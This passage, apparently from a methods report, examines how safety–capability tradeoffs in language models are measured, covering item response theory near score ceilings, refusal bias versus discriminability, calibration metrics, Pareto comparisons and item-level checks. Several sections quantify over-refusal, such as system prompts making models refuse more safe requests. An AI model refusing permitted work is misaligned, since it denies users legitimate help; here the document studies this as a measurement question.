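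Benchmarks that used a language model as judge tended to rank AI models similarly. Sharing this scoring method predicted similar rankings better than being intended to measure the same thing did. This makes it more plausible that string matching contributed to the "contextual harm" factor.

Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI, reached similar conclusions by a different route. Ai2 fitted an item response model with several abilities to the results of 100 AI models on 16 benchmarks, without telling the software which benchmarks were meant to measure safety. Two main dimensions emerged, which Ai2 identified as safety and general reasoning. Most benchmarks of harmful requests lined up with safety, although HarmBench's copyright items again stood apart. Two other benchmarks that researchers use to measure safety lined up with reasoning:

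| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with reasoning | Correlation with safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Reliance on social stereotypes | 0.85 | −0.06 |
| WMDP | Lack of dangerous technical knowledge | −0.89 | 0.21 |

BBQ can make a safety measure look worse than it is, while WMDP can make one look better. A typical BBQ question describes an ambiguous situation, and the correct answer is that the text doesn't say who is at fault, or strong, or rude. A model that reasons badly may miss this without being prejudiced. If a safety measure damaged reasoning, the BBQ score could fall, and the measure would seem to have made the model more biased as well as less able. On WMDP, a model scores as safer when it fails to answer questions on subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. Damage to the model's general knowledge would appear as a gain in safety, and the researcher would find a tradeoff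 even if the measure had only made the model less capable.

These correlations come from comparing different AI models, so they don't show how the scores would move when developers change one model. A safety measure could reduce bias without affecting reasoning, even though the two usually go together. Ai2's models all date from March 2025 or earlier, and a different selection of benchmarks could produce different dimensions. To test whether losing ability changes the safety score by itself, developers can train a control copy on neutral data until it loses a similar amount of ability, then measure its safety score.

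### Nearly five units near the ceiling

Many safety scores are close to 100%, and item response theory can appear to solve this problem by spreading them out. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) fitted the two-parameter model to six safety benchmarks. On Anthropic Red Team, a set of 1,000 human-written adversarial dialogues, 67 of 77 AI models had safety scores above 0.95, but those 67 models' estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Two models that scored 0.957 and 0.999 could be "nearly five standard units" apart.

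The first model gave about 43 unsafe responses and the second gave one. A difference that large is very unlikely to be chance, so the second model was almost certainly safer on this test. But the raw counts already show that, and on every benchmark the estimated abilities put the models in nearly the same order as the scores did. The estimates add a measure of how large the gap is, which is much less certain.

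One unsafe response is little evidence of how rare such responses are. If the responses are independent, the 95% interval for the safer model's true rate runs from about 0.03 to 5.6 per 1,000. The other model's rate could be anywhere from 7 to about 1,700 times as high. With only one failure, no statistical model can estimate the distance between the two models precisely without further assumptions.

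Here, much of the apparent precision comes from the prior. Spagliardi and colleagues assume that abilities follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which pulls extreme estimates towards 0. Their published formula shows how strong the pull is. If every item had a discrimination of 1, the estimate would settle where

expected unsafe responses − observed unsafe responses = θ.

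For the weaker model, with an ability of 1.19, the fitted curve would expect about 44 unsafe responses, close to the 43 observed. For the stronger one, at 6.06, it would expect about seven, when the model gave only one. A wider prior would pull less. If the expected number of unsafe responses falls by a factor of e with each unit of ability, as it does when all the items are far below the model's level, the results are roughly these:

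| Standard deviation of the prior | Ability of the stronger model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1 |
| 2 | 7.0 |
| No prior | 8.0 |

The weaker model's estimate would barely move, so the same responses could give a gap of anywhere from five to seven units. The published formula would give a standard error of only about 0.35 for the stronger model in this example, because the formula treats the prior and the item values as correct.

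The phrase "standard units" can also mislead, because the unit is the standard deviation of the prior. A gap of five units is therefore not five standard deviations among the models tested. Only 12% of a standard normal distribution lies above 1.19, but 87% of the AI models had abilities above that value.

The item values are also uncertain, as they usually are when nearly every AI model passes an item. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their AI models into two halves and fitted each half without priors on the items. The 25 AdvBench items with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 28% of that discrimination in the other. Adding priors raised this to 68%.

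As on capability benchmarks, marking errors matter most near the ceiling. Spagliardi and colleagues count a response as safe only if a language model judge puts it in the highest safety category. If the judge wrongly rejected one safe response in 200, a perfectly safe model would score about 0.995. In log-odds, 0.995 and 0.999 are 1.6 apart, so a few questionable verdicts could account for a third of the gap between the two models. Researchers who need to know how much safer the second model is should have people check all 44 responses marked unsafe and a sample of the safe ones, then test both models on harder prompts.

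### When too much is as bad as too little

A model that refused everything would score perfectly on a test of harmful requests. The two-parameter model assumes that higher ability never lowers the chance of success, which is reasonable for arithmetic but not for caution. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different model for propensities, meaning a system's tendencies to behave in certain ways. In one example, an AI system chooses between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option has the highest average payoff, $15. An overly cautious system takes the $10 and an overly risk-seeking one takes the 1% chance of $500, so both fail the item.

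They give each item a band of propensities within which a model is likely to succeed:

P = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)),

where θ is the model's propensity, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the band, a sets how sharply success falls away at the limits, and A scales the curve so that it peaks at 100%. (They also make a larger for narrow bands.) With a band from −1 to 1 and a basic slope of 1, the chance of success is 100% at a propensity of 0, 57% at either limit, and 7% at −2 or 2. If the upper limit is infinite, so that there is no such thing as too much, the formula becomes the ordinary two-parameter model.

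An ordinary ability model would give the models at −2 and 2 the same low ability, although the first is too reckless and the second too timid. Developers need to tell them apart because the same safety measure would help one and harm the other. If the measure added 2 to every propensity, the reckless model would go from 7% to 100%, while a model that started at 0 would go from 100% to 7%.

To test the approach, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues prompted six families of language models towards either extreme of four propensities, including risk aversion and a tendency to answer without knowing. Propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks, and using both propensities and capabilities gave better predictions than using either alone. GPT-4.1 set the limits of the bands by rating items against written descriptions of levels from −3 to 3, so the steps between levels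 may not be equal.

For refusals, researchers can often avoid the problem by keeping harmful and harmless requests apart. Greater strictness always helps on the first and always hurts on the second, and success has a peak in the middle only when a test mixes them. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study decisions under uncertainty, then turns the two refusal rates into one number for judgement and another for strictness:

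d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½(z(H) + z(F)).

H is the share of unsafe requests the model refuses, F is the share of safe requests it refuses, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher d′ means the model is better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones. A lower c means it refuses more readily.

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) reports d′ and c for 13 AI models under eight kinds of system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. The average c was 0.30 with prompts that told models to refuse unsafe requests and 0.55 with prompts that told them to answer directly, and every model had a lower c with the refusal prompts. Effects on d′ were smaller and varied between models. At a typical d′ of 2.4, lowering c from 0.55 to 0.30 would raise refusals of unsafe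 requests from 74% to 82%, and refusals of safe ones from 4% to 7%.

The model had only become stricter, although the eight-point rise alone would look like a safety gain. A safety measure that lowers c trades one kind of error for another, and a sentence in the system prompt might do the same without reducing capability. Raising d′ allows fewer errors of both kinds. Separating c from d′ assumes that the evidence behind each decision follows two normal curves of equal spread, and Gupta and Tanwisuth tested the three leading commercial models on at most 30 requests each.

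### Scores for stated confidence

The most common measure of confidence calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (nₘ/N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|,

where nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total. Zero is the best possible value.

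The ECE depends on how answers are grouped into bins. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on half its answers and 70% on the other half, and is right 80% of the time in each half. With a separate bin for each confidence level, the ECE is 0.10. With a single bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 80%, so the ECE is 0. Real cases are less extreme. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that the ECE of GPT-5.2 on MMLU differed by up to about 13% between 10 and 20 bins, because the model used only a few confidence values for nearly all its answers.

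Rankings can be more stable than the size of the differences between the things ranked. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) compared a model's original confidence scores with two corrected versions under five binning rules, and all five gave the same order. But the two corrected versions differed in expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.035 with ten bins of equal width and by 0.014 with ten bins holding equal numbers of answers. A claim that a safety measure lowers accuracy by two points "per 0.01 of ECE" would therefore change by a factor of 2.5 depending on which of these two rules was used.

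A model can also have a low ECE without giving useful confidence scores. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) notes that a model can bring its ECE close to zero by always giving its average accuracy as its confidence. If it is right 80% of the time and assigns 80% confidence to every answer, the scores don't help users decide which answers to check.

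The Brier score avoids this weakness. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets the best expected score by stating its true chance of being right. It needs no bins, but it also depends on accuracy, which is a drawback when measuring a tradeoff. A model that always states its exact accuracy, p, has a Brier score of p(1 − p). If its accuracy falls from 90% to 70% and it lowers its stated confidence to match, its score worsens from 0.09 to 0.21 even though it remains perfectly calibrated. Plotting accuracy against the Brier score would therefore count the same loss of ability on both axes.

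The two measures can disagree about real models. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 AI models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state a probability with each answer:

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.141 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.183 | 0.110 |

Lower is better in the last two columns, so Opus 4.5 has the better Brier score and Sonnet 4.5 the better ECE. The two measures can disagree because ECE compares confidence with accuracy in each bin, while the Brier score also improves when a model is right more often and when it gives right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

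AUROC, another name for the AUC that researchers use to judge difficulty predictions, measures part of that last quality, namely how often a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one. Since it depends only on the order of the confidence values, it stays the same if a model becomes more confident about everything. It suits a user who wants to know which answers to check first, but it can't show whether answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. It makes sense for a tradeoff study to report all three measures with the binning rule, and to treat a safety gain as established only if it doesn't depend on any one of them.

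### Interpretability without an answer key

Researchers can count refusals and right answers, but they can't score interpretability the same way because nobody has a list of the correct explanations of what a language model is doing. Much of the research on measuring interpretability concerns sparse autoencoders, add-on networks that break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope each feature stands for something a person can recognise, such as a language or a profession.

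One common test has a language model describe a feature in a sentence, then checks whether the sentence helps predict when the feature will be active. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, object that the score depends on both the clarity of the feature and the quality of the sentence, so a language model that writes better descriptions could raise the score without any change to the network being studied.

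*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) checked six tests from SAEBench, the standard suite. The right answers for real language models were unknown, so the paper checked for properties that a sound test should at least have: its results should be steady, its scores should improve as an autoencoder trains, and they should match the truth on artificial data whose features the researcher designed. Two tests failed badly. At some settings, their scores fell during training, and one test's scores became negatively correlated with true quality on the artificial data. The most reliable test, which used 113 datasets to check whether a few features were enough to identify a concept, still had trouble separating variants of one design.

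The tests agreed moderately about very different autoencoders, with an average rank correlation of 0.44, but hardly at all about similar ones, where it was 0.08. An interpretability score may therefore put two similar systems in the wrong order, so there is little point in asking whether its units are equal. If an interpretable architecture lowers accuracy by three points, the best evidence of its benefit comes from a task with a checkable result. For instance, researchers could plant known faults in models with and without that architecture and count how many each team of inspectors finds.

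### What survives without a shared unit

Some conclusions need only the order of the results on each axis. One version of a model dominates another if it is at least as good on both axes and better on one. The versions that no other version dominates form the Pareto set. *Pareto Set Characterization in Constrained Multiobjective Optimization and the COBI Problem Generator* (2026) states that any strictly increasing transformation of the axes leaves this set unchanged. If version A scores higher than version B on a capability test and gives fewer harmful answers, A dominates B whether the results are expressed in points, logits or any other scale that keeps the order.

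In the *Safety Tax* experiment, for example, LIMO-32B scored better on both capability and safety before SafeChain training than after it. The increase of ten harmful answers in 1,000 could easily be chance, so a more cautious reading is that SafeChain reduced capability with no visible gain in safety. Neither reading requires an exchange rate between capability and safety.

Dominance has to hold on each benchmark separately, because rescaling the benchmarks can change which version has the higher average. It also becomes rarer as researchers add axes. A version that refuses more harmful requests and keeps its mathematical ability may still refuse more harmless requests, and then neither version dominates. For s1.1-32B, SafeChain left the model more capable and DirectRefusal left it safer, so the order of their results on each axis doesn't determine which is better.

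It is tempting to settle it by calculating how much ability each method costs per unit of safety. These are the rates for s1.1-32B, with GPQA as the capability test and the share of harmful answers as the safety test:

| Step | Points lost per point of safety | Logits lost per logit of safety |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training to SafeChain | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| SafeChain to DirectRefusal | 0.54 | 0.16 |

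In points, the capability lost per unit of safety gained more than doubles at the second step, which suggests stopping at SafeChain. In logits, it falls, even though both columns use the same results. The slope and bend of a tradeoff curve depend on the units of both axes, so a point where the capability loss starts to rise steeply may exist on one scale and not on another. *Exploration of Pareto-preserving Search Space Transformations in Multi-objective Test Functions* (2026) deliberately made tradeoff curves more concave by applying order-preserving transformations, which didn't change which solutions dominated which.

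Summaries of a whole curve have the same weakness. A popular one, hypervolume, is the area between the curve and a chosen worst point. *Joint Entropy Search for Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization* (2022) shows how rescaling the axes can change which of two sets has the larger hypervolume, although the Pareto set stays the same.

Comparing methods with one axis fixed depends less on the choice of scale. A developer can require that a model give harmful answers to no more than 1% of test prompts, then pick the most capable version that qualifies. The choice is the same whether the limit is written as 1% or as −4.6 logits. If one method gives higher capability than another at every level of safety that both can reach, that ranking also holds on any scale. Canale's definition of capability cost has this advantage because it fixes a safety target first, though someone still has to choose the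 target.

### Setting an exchange rate

When one version is safer and the other is more capable, and there is no fixed target, the choice depends on how much capability a given amount of safety is worth. We can't settle that with a better statistical model, because it depends on how bad the harms are and how valuable the lost work is. The question is easier to pose in percentage points than in logits, as long as the tests resemble real use.

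Take the company that handles 10,000 customer requests a month and pays £5 for each failure. Suppose 1% of the requests are attempts to get harmful help, and a safety measure cuts the share of those attempts that succeed from 30% to 5%. The measure also lowers the success rate on ordinary requests by two percentage points. Each month the company avoids 25 harmful answers and has 198 more ordinary failures, which cost £990. The measure is worth having if preventing one harmful answer is worth more than about £40.

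If only 0.1% of requests are attempts at harm, the threshold rises to about £400. Neither benchmark score has changed, so no single figure for "points lost per point of safety" could be right for both cases. The threshold also doesn't show whether a harmful answer actually does that much harm. A rude joke probably does less than £40 of harm, but working instructions for a weapon would do far more than £400, much of it to people who have no say in the company's decision.

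## Checking whether one scale fits both versions of a model

Lost capability is easiest to weigh against gained safety when the loss is a single number. In an item response model, that number is k, the difference in ability between an AI model without the safety measure and the same model with it. It summarises the change accurately only if the measure moved the AI model along the ability scale and left the relative difficulty of the items unchanged. For example, an item that was a logit harder than another before the safety measure must still be a logit harder afterwards. Refusal training may well break this assumption, because developers intend it to change how a model handles some topics and not others.

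### A loss in chemistry only

Suppose a benchmark has 500 equally difficult items, 100 of them about chemistry, and an AI model's ability is one logit above that difficulty. Refusal training lowers its log-odds of success by 1.0 on the chemistry items and doesn't affect the rest. A researcher then fits the one-parameter model with a single shift in ability:

| Items | Before | After | Prediction from a single shift |
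|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry (100) | 73.1% | 50.0% | 68.5% |
| Other (400) | 73.1% | 73.1% | 68.5% |
| All 500 | 73.1% | 68.5% | 68.5% |

The estimate of k is 0.22. It reproduces the total score, but it predicts less than a quarter of the actual loss in chemistry and a loss of nearly five points on the other items, where there was none.

The estimate also depends on how much chemistry the benchmark contains. It would be 0 on a benchmark with no chemistry, 0.53 on one that was half chemistry and 1.0 on one that was all chemistry. Two teams using benchmarks with different mixes of questions could therefore report very different capability costs for the same safety measure without either making a mistake. Linking their benchmarks would not reconcile the figures, because linking is valid only if a loss on one benchmark implies a corresponding loss on the other.

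### Testing for differential item functioning

An item shows differential item functioning if it is easier or harder for one group than for another of the same ability. A lower success rate counts only if the item is harder for the group than its other results suggest, since a weaker group does worse on every item. Here the two groups are the versions of an AI model with and without the safety measure.

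One way to test for it is to add an interaction between the safety measure and the type of item:

log-odds of success = θ − b − kS − gSC,

where S is 1 for the version with the safety measure and C is 1 for chemistry items. The coefficient g is the extra loss on chemistry. In the example, k would come out near 0 and g near 1.0. With one attempt at each item, the 95% interval for g would be about 0.33 to 1.67, enough to reject a uniform loss.

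A researcher who doesn't suspect a particular topic can test every item separately, but this takes many attempts per item. With 50 attempts by each version, the standard error of the shift on one chemistry item would be about 0.43 logits, so a shift of 1.0 logits would be barely distinguishable from noise. Testing 500 items at the usual 5% level would also flag about 25 by chance even if none had changed, so researchers control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged items that are false alarms.

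The other approach is to fit the difficulties twice, once to a group of AI models without the safety measure and once to the same models with it. The researcher lines up the two fits with anchors, and the choice of anchors affects the result:

| Anchors | Shift in chemistry difficulty | Shift in other items | Loss of ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-chemistry items | 1.0 harder | none | 0 |
| All items | 0.8 harder | 0.2 easier | 0.2 |
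| Chemistry items | none | 1.0 easier | 1.0 |

All three rows predict identical answers, so no statistical test can distinguish them. The researcher has to choose anchors that they have no reason to think the safety measure affected, such as ordinary arithmetic, and should choose them before seeing the results.

Even within chemistry, a single shift in log-odds may not fit every item. If the model refused 32% of chemistry items at random and otherwise answered as before, its success rate would fall from 73.1% to 50%, as in the example. But the same refusals would lower the log-odds of success by 3.2 on an easy item that it used to solve 98% of the time, and by only 0.4 on a hard item that it used to solve 12% of the time. It would be more accurate to report that the model refused 32% of chemistry items and did as well as before on the rest.

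### Item values that do not carry over

In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested whether items keep their properties when translated. The questions changed while the AI models stayed the same, the reverse of a safety comparison, but the method is similar. They ran just over 100 AI models on MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and on 400 Global MMLU questions in seven languages. They used the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages as anchors.

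On average, 48.3% of the MGSM items tested and 31.8% of the Global MMLU items were significantly easier or harder than in English, after allowing for the overall difficulty of each language. The average size of the shift was 1.14 logits on MGSM and 1.50 on Global MMLU.

Item difficulty carried over best between languages. On a measure of agreement between rankings that runs from 0 to 1, MGSM items scored 0.54 for difficulty, 0.41 for the guessing floor and about 0.18 for discrimination. The three-parameter model usually fit the results within a language best, but its values were less useful in another language. Dhar and colleagues used values from one language to select Global MMLU items, then ranked new AI models on those items in another language. The rank correlation with the full test was 0.88 for the one-parameter model and 0.73 for the three-parameter model. A better fit to existing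 results is therefore a weak reason to prefer a more complicated statistical model when the item values have to apply to a new version of an AI model.

Model rankings on MGSM carried over well (a correlation of about 0.95) even though nearly half the items had shifted in difficulty. Shifts in opposite directions largely cancel out when the models differ a lot in ability, but they matter more when measuring a small capability cost. If 250 items shifted at random by an average of 1.14 logits, the mean difficulty would have a 95% margin of about ±0.18 logits, almost as large as a capability cost of 0.2 logits. Safety training probably disturbs most items less than translation does, but researchers would have to test this to know. The models Dhar and colleagues studied all had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

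### Equal scores from different items

Two AI models can also have nearly the same score but succeed on different items. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, studied this with 1,348 AI models and 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Their statistical model places every AI model and every item on a two-dimensional map and estimates the positions along with everything else:

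log-odds of success = θ − b − distance between AI model and item.

Items with the same correct answer often ended up close together. The Web of Lies task has 122 items whose answer is "Yes" and 128 whose answer is "No". One AI model got all the "Yes" items right and all the "No" items wrong, while another did the opposite. If safety training made the first model answer like the second, all 250 results would change, but the score would only rise from 48.8% to 51.2%. A scale that measures a single ability would show this as a slight improvement.

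On 2,158 items, exactly one of two models, a version of Microsoft's Phi-3 and a version of DeepSeek-R1, was right, but their benchmark totals differed by only 14 correct answers. Estimating k from those disagreements gives about 0.01 logits. The disagreements alone don't prove that a single ability is inadequate, because two identical models with an even chance on every item would disagree on half of them. Predictions of unseen results are better evidence. In a separate analysis of 100 AI models, adding the map improved these predictions in all ten trials, even after allowing for each model's tendency to do better on items with particular answers.

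Luo and colleagues also estimated how much those tendencies contributed to each AI model's score. Removing this contribution moved the Phi model from 396th to 814th place and the DeepSeek model from 344th to 97th. The adjusted ranking is not necessarily better. In another test with 17 models, a similar adjustment for answer labels such as A and B made the ranking agree less with one based on the full text of the answers, with the correlation falling from 0.98 to 0.88.

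### How many AI models a fit needs

All these methods rely on estimated item values, which may be poor. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated benchmark results under 18,000 conditions, with realistic item values and abilities taken from six benchmarks. They compared four ways of fitting the models:

- Marginal maximum likelihood averages over an assumed distribution of abilities while it estimates the items.
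- Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws many plausible sets of values.
- Variational inference approximates the range of plausible values with a simpler distribution, which is faster.
- A neural estimator trains a pair of networks, one for AI models and one for items.

Classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. Methods that scale better could give unreliable rankings and item values when there were few AI models or when the models' abilities were not normally distributed. Benchmark data often have both problems, since leaderboards tend to contain clusters of similar models.

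Two popular software packages failed in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026). The classical package mirt returned no usable values with 2,000 or 5,000 items, and py-irt, which uses variational inference, was much less accurate than the alternatives. Adding items improved the ability estimates but had little effect on the item values, which improved only with more AI models.

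Bulut cites Jiang and colleagues' finding that 30 test takers are too few to estimate item values well. In the simulations of *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026), the one-parameter model needed at least 64 test takers for accurate values, and the two-parameter model's errors stayed large until there were 128. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) cites a traditional minimum of 200 for the two-parameter model. Its own fit, with only 15 AI models, did not converge, and the estimated abilities ran from −15.9 to 11.1. On the one-parameter scale, that gap of 27 logits would mean the highest-rated model's odds of success were hundreds of billions of times the lowest's. These figures suggest using the one-parameter model with fewer than about 130 AI models, and not drawing conclusions about individual items with fewer than about 60.

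Takayama and Shimizu (2026) point out in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* that querying the same AI model again may reduce noise but doesn't create another independent test taker. *Item Response Scaling Laws* found that two test takers were enough for the one-parameter model if the data were success probabilities, which repeated attempts can estimate, instead of single right or wrong answers. But that simulation assumed that each item was equally hard for everyone, which is what a test for differential item functioning is meant to check.

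### Related models and related items

Variants of one base model are not fully independent test takers either. They share most of their training, so they tend to fail on the same items for the same reasons. Suppose 100 AI models belong to ten families of ten, and the errors of any two members of a family have a correlation of 0.5. For estimating an item's difficulty, they are worth about

100/(1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 18

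independent AI models. Software that treats them as 100 will report standard errors less than half as large as they should be. To reduce the problem, *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* selected its 114 AI models so that no two had patterns of right and wrong answers with a correlation of 0.8 or more.

Using safety-trained variants to estimate the item difficulties can also hide part of the capability loss. If half the AI models in the fit had lost one logit on chemistry, the chemistry items would look about half a logit harder than they are for the unaffected models. A safety-trained model's shortfall in chemistry would then appear to be about 0.5 logits instead of 1.0. It is better to fit the difficulties to AI models without the safety measure, and to leave out both versions of the model under study.

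Items can be related too. A model that misreads a passage may get every question about it wrong, but item response models assume that answers are independent once ability and the item values are fixed (local independence). With 500 items in groups of five and a correlation of 0.3 within groups, the formula above gives an effective total of about 227 items. One remedy is a testlet model, which adds a term for how well each AI model does on each group. Another is to calculate the standard error from whole groups instead of single items.

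### One ability or several

If a safety measure affects some skills more than others, a statistical model with several abilities may describe the loss better. For two abilities, a common form is

log-odds of success = a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d,

where a₁ and a₂ are how strongly the item draws on each ability and d sets its overall difficulty. The capability cost then becomes a pair of numbers, one for each ability.

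A 2026 extension of Epoch AI's index uses four abilities: fluid intelligence (mostly abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long tasks), and performance on older question-answering benchmarks. It also includes human scores, which are hard to fit on one scale because most people do well on abstract puzzles and badly on PhD-level science, while many AI models do the opposite. The four-ability version predicted left-out scores much better than a single-ability version did.

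However, the data were too sparse to determine the four abilities without extra assumptions. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test taker and benchmark had a score, and repeated fits produced different estimates of the abilities. The fits agreed only after assumptions were added to the statistical model, including that each new release in a family of AI models tends to improve on the last. That assumption would be a poor one for measuring capability costs, because if a researcher entered the safety-trained version as a later release, the assumption would raise that version's estimated ability and hide part of the loss.

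Four abilities might also be too few. Chemistry, biology and advanced mathematics benchmarks all help to define the scientific ability, so a model that refused only chemistry questions would appear to have become worse at science in general. The abilities are also partly arbitrary because, without further constraints, rotating the axes that represent them leaves the predictions unchanged. The same loss can therefore appear in one ability in one fit and in two abilities in another. Measuring losses by topic avoids this problem, since the results don't depend on the choice of axes.

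### Checking the scale, step by step

Before checking the scale, a researcher should make sure that the fit has converged. Sun, Yu and colleagues estimated difficulties with MCMC and monitored whether separate runs agreed, how many effectively independent draws they had, and how often the sampler had numerical problems.

The first check is held-out prediction, in which the researcher hides some of the results, fits the statistical model to the rest and measures how well it predicts the hidden ones. The usual measure is log loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the statistical model gave to the actual result. A lower log loss is better. In Luo and colleagues' analysis, adding the map reduced log loss from 0.354 to 0.332, so the typical probability given to the actual result rose from 70% to 72%.

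In the chemistry example, a model with a single shift has a log loss of 0.62 on the safety-trained version's answers, compared with 0.60 for a model with a separate shift for chemistry. The difference is small because most items are not about chemistry. On the chemistry items alone, the single-shift model has a log loss of 0.77, worse than the 0.69 from predicting a 50% chance of a correct answer on every item. If extra terms improve the predictions, the researcher should report the separate capability losses instead of a single k.

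Which results the researcher hides also matters. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that models with one and three abilities differed much less in interpolation than in extrapolation. One ability may therefore be enough to fill gaps in a benchmark's results but not to predict the loss on a different kind of task. To support a claim about other benchmarks, researchers need to hide whole benchmarks.

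The next check is to average the residuals, the actual results minus the predicted ones, within each topic. In the example, the safety-trained version does 18.5 points worse than predicted on chemistry and 4.6 points better on everything else. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* expressed such differences in logits by keeping the item values fixed and re-estimating each AI model's ability on each subset of items. Reward models typically differed from their own average by 0.2 to 0.5 logits. Because an AI model may have been weak in a topic before the safety measure, researchers should run this check on both versions and subtract one result from the other. If one topic changed by clearly more than the others, they should report the cost for each topic with its margin of error.

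The researcher can then test the estimation by simulation. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) describes how to generate artificial answers from the fitted values, refit the statistical model to them and compare the new values with the originals. For a capability cost, the artificial data should contain a known loss, such as 0.2 logits. The method has failed if the average estimate is quite different from 0.2, or if far fewer than 95% of the 95% intervals contain 0.2. In Bulut's simulations, the intervals for untried combinations of AI model and scaffold contained the true ability only 82% to 92% of the time. Researchers who find such low coverage should widen their intervals. If the estimates are biased, they should go back to a simpler statistical model or report only the change in score.

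The published procedure adjusts the new values to have the same mean and standard deviation as the originals before comparing them, which would hide a fit that shrank every difference by a third. A capability cost is a difference, so researchers should compare costs without this adjustment. Simulation also can't show that the statistical model is wrong, because the simulated data are generated from that model.

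The researcher then refits the scale without each benchmark in turn. Suppose five benchmarks have equal influence, and the capability cost is 1.0 on a chemistry benchmark and 0 on the other four. The overall cost is about 0.20. It drops to 0 without the chemistry benchmark and rises to 0.25 without any one of the others. When a result depends this much on one benchmark, the researcher should name the benchmark and report the cost with and without it. It is also useful to refit the scale without each AI model in turn, since a single model can change the results. When Luo and colleagues added one small model to a group of 17, their estimate of how much the scoring method affected the clustering of items rose from 0.063 to 0.091.

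The last check is to try other curves. Besides the two- and three-parameter models, researchers can use a four-parameter model,

P = c + (d − c)σ(a(θ − b)),

where d is a ceiling that even the most able AI model can't exceed. A low ceiling can be a sign of a wrong answer key. In a version of the model with its own ceiling for each topic, it could also represent refusals, since a model that refuses 32% of chemistry items can't solve more than 68% of them. Four-parameter fits can settle on a poor solution, so it is worth starting them from several different values.

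The choice of curve can make a large difference. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared the scores of six AI models on MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro. A one-unit difference on MMLU corresponded to a difference on MMLU-Pro of 0.98 in logits, 1.31 in percentage points and 1.98 on a logarithmic scale. Six models are too few to choose between these scales statistically. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure from a one-to-one relationship in logits would take about 23 models. If the size of a capability cost varies this much between reasonable curves, a paper should report the range. If its sign varies, the paper should not claim a loss or gain in ability, though it can still report the change in score.

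### Publishing the results for each item

Researchers outside the team cannot run these checks from total scores alone. A fall from 73.1% to 68.5% could come from a loss of 0.22 logits on every item, or from a loss of 1.0 logits on chemistry items and none elsewhere. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that researchers should by default publish each item's content, the test conditions, the responses and the scores. Its collection, OpenEval, has more than 10.7 million responses from 444 AI models to over 160,000 items. Each dataset covers between 11 and 252 AI models, so some still have too few for a reliable fit.

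Luo and colleagues' records show which items each AI model got right, but not what it answered. The researchers could see that one model had solved every "Yes" item and no "No" item in Web of Lies, but could not confirm that it had said "Yes" each time. For a safety measure, the most useful records would include each version's response on every attempt, the mark that response received and whether it was a refusal.

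A common objection to publishing test questions is that they can end up in training data. Developers can reduce this risk by publishing item numbers and topics in place of the questions and responses, along with the marks and refusals for both versions of the model. Other researchers could then repeat the statistical checks, but they would have to trust the developers' marking.

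## Expressing the cost as compute, time or task length

Suppose a lab finds that an interpretable architecture lowers ability by 0.05 units on Epoch AI's original scale, about a twentieth of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. That figure doesn't help the lab decide whether the loss is acceptable. Labs budget for computing power and plan in months, so it makes sense to convert the loss into compute or time. Each conversion relies on a second estimated relationship, which adds its own error.

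### How much compute the cost is worth

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the natural unit for someone planning a training run. Converting to this unit means finding how much less compute an unmodified model would need to perform as well as the modified one.

Researchers usually start from validation loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Despite the name, it is an error score and not an amount of lost ability. It falls with compute roughly as a power law,

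L = A × C^α,

where L is the validation loss, C is the compute, A is a constant and α is a small negative number. If a modification multiplies the validation loss by 1 + x, an unmodified model would do equally badly with compute C′, where

C′/C = (1 + x)^(1/α).

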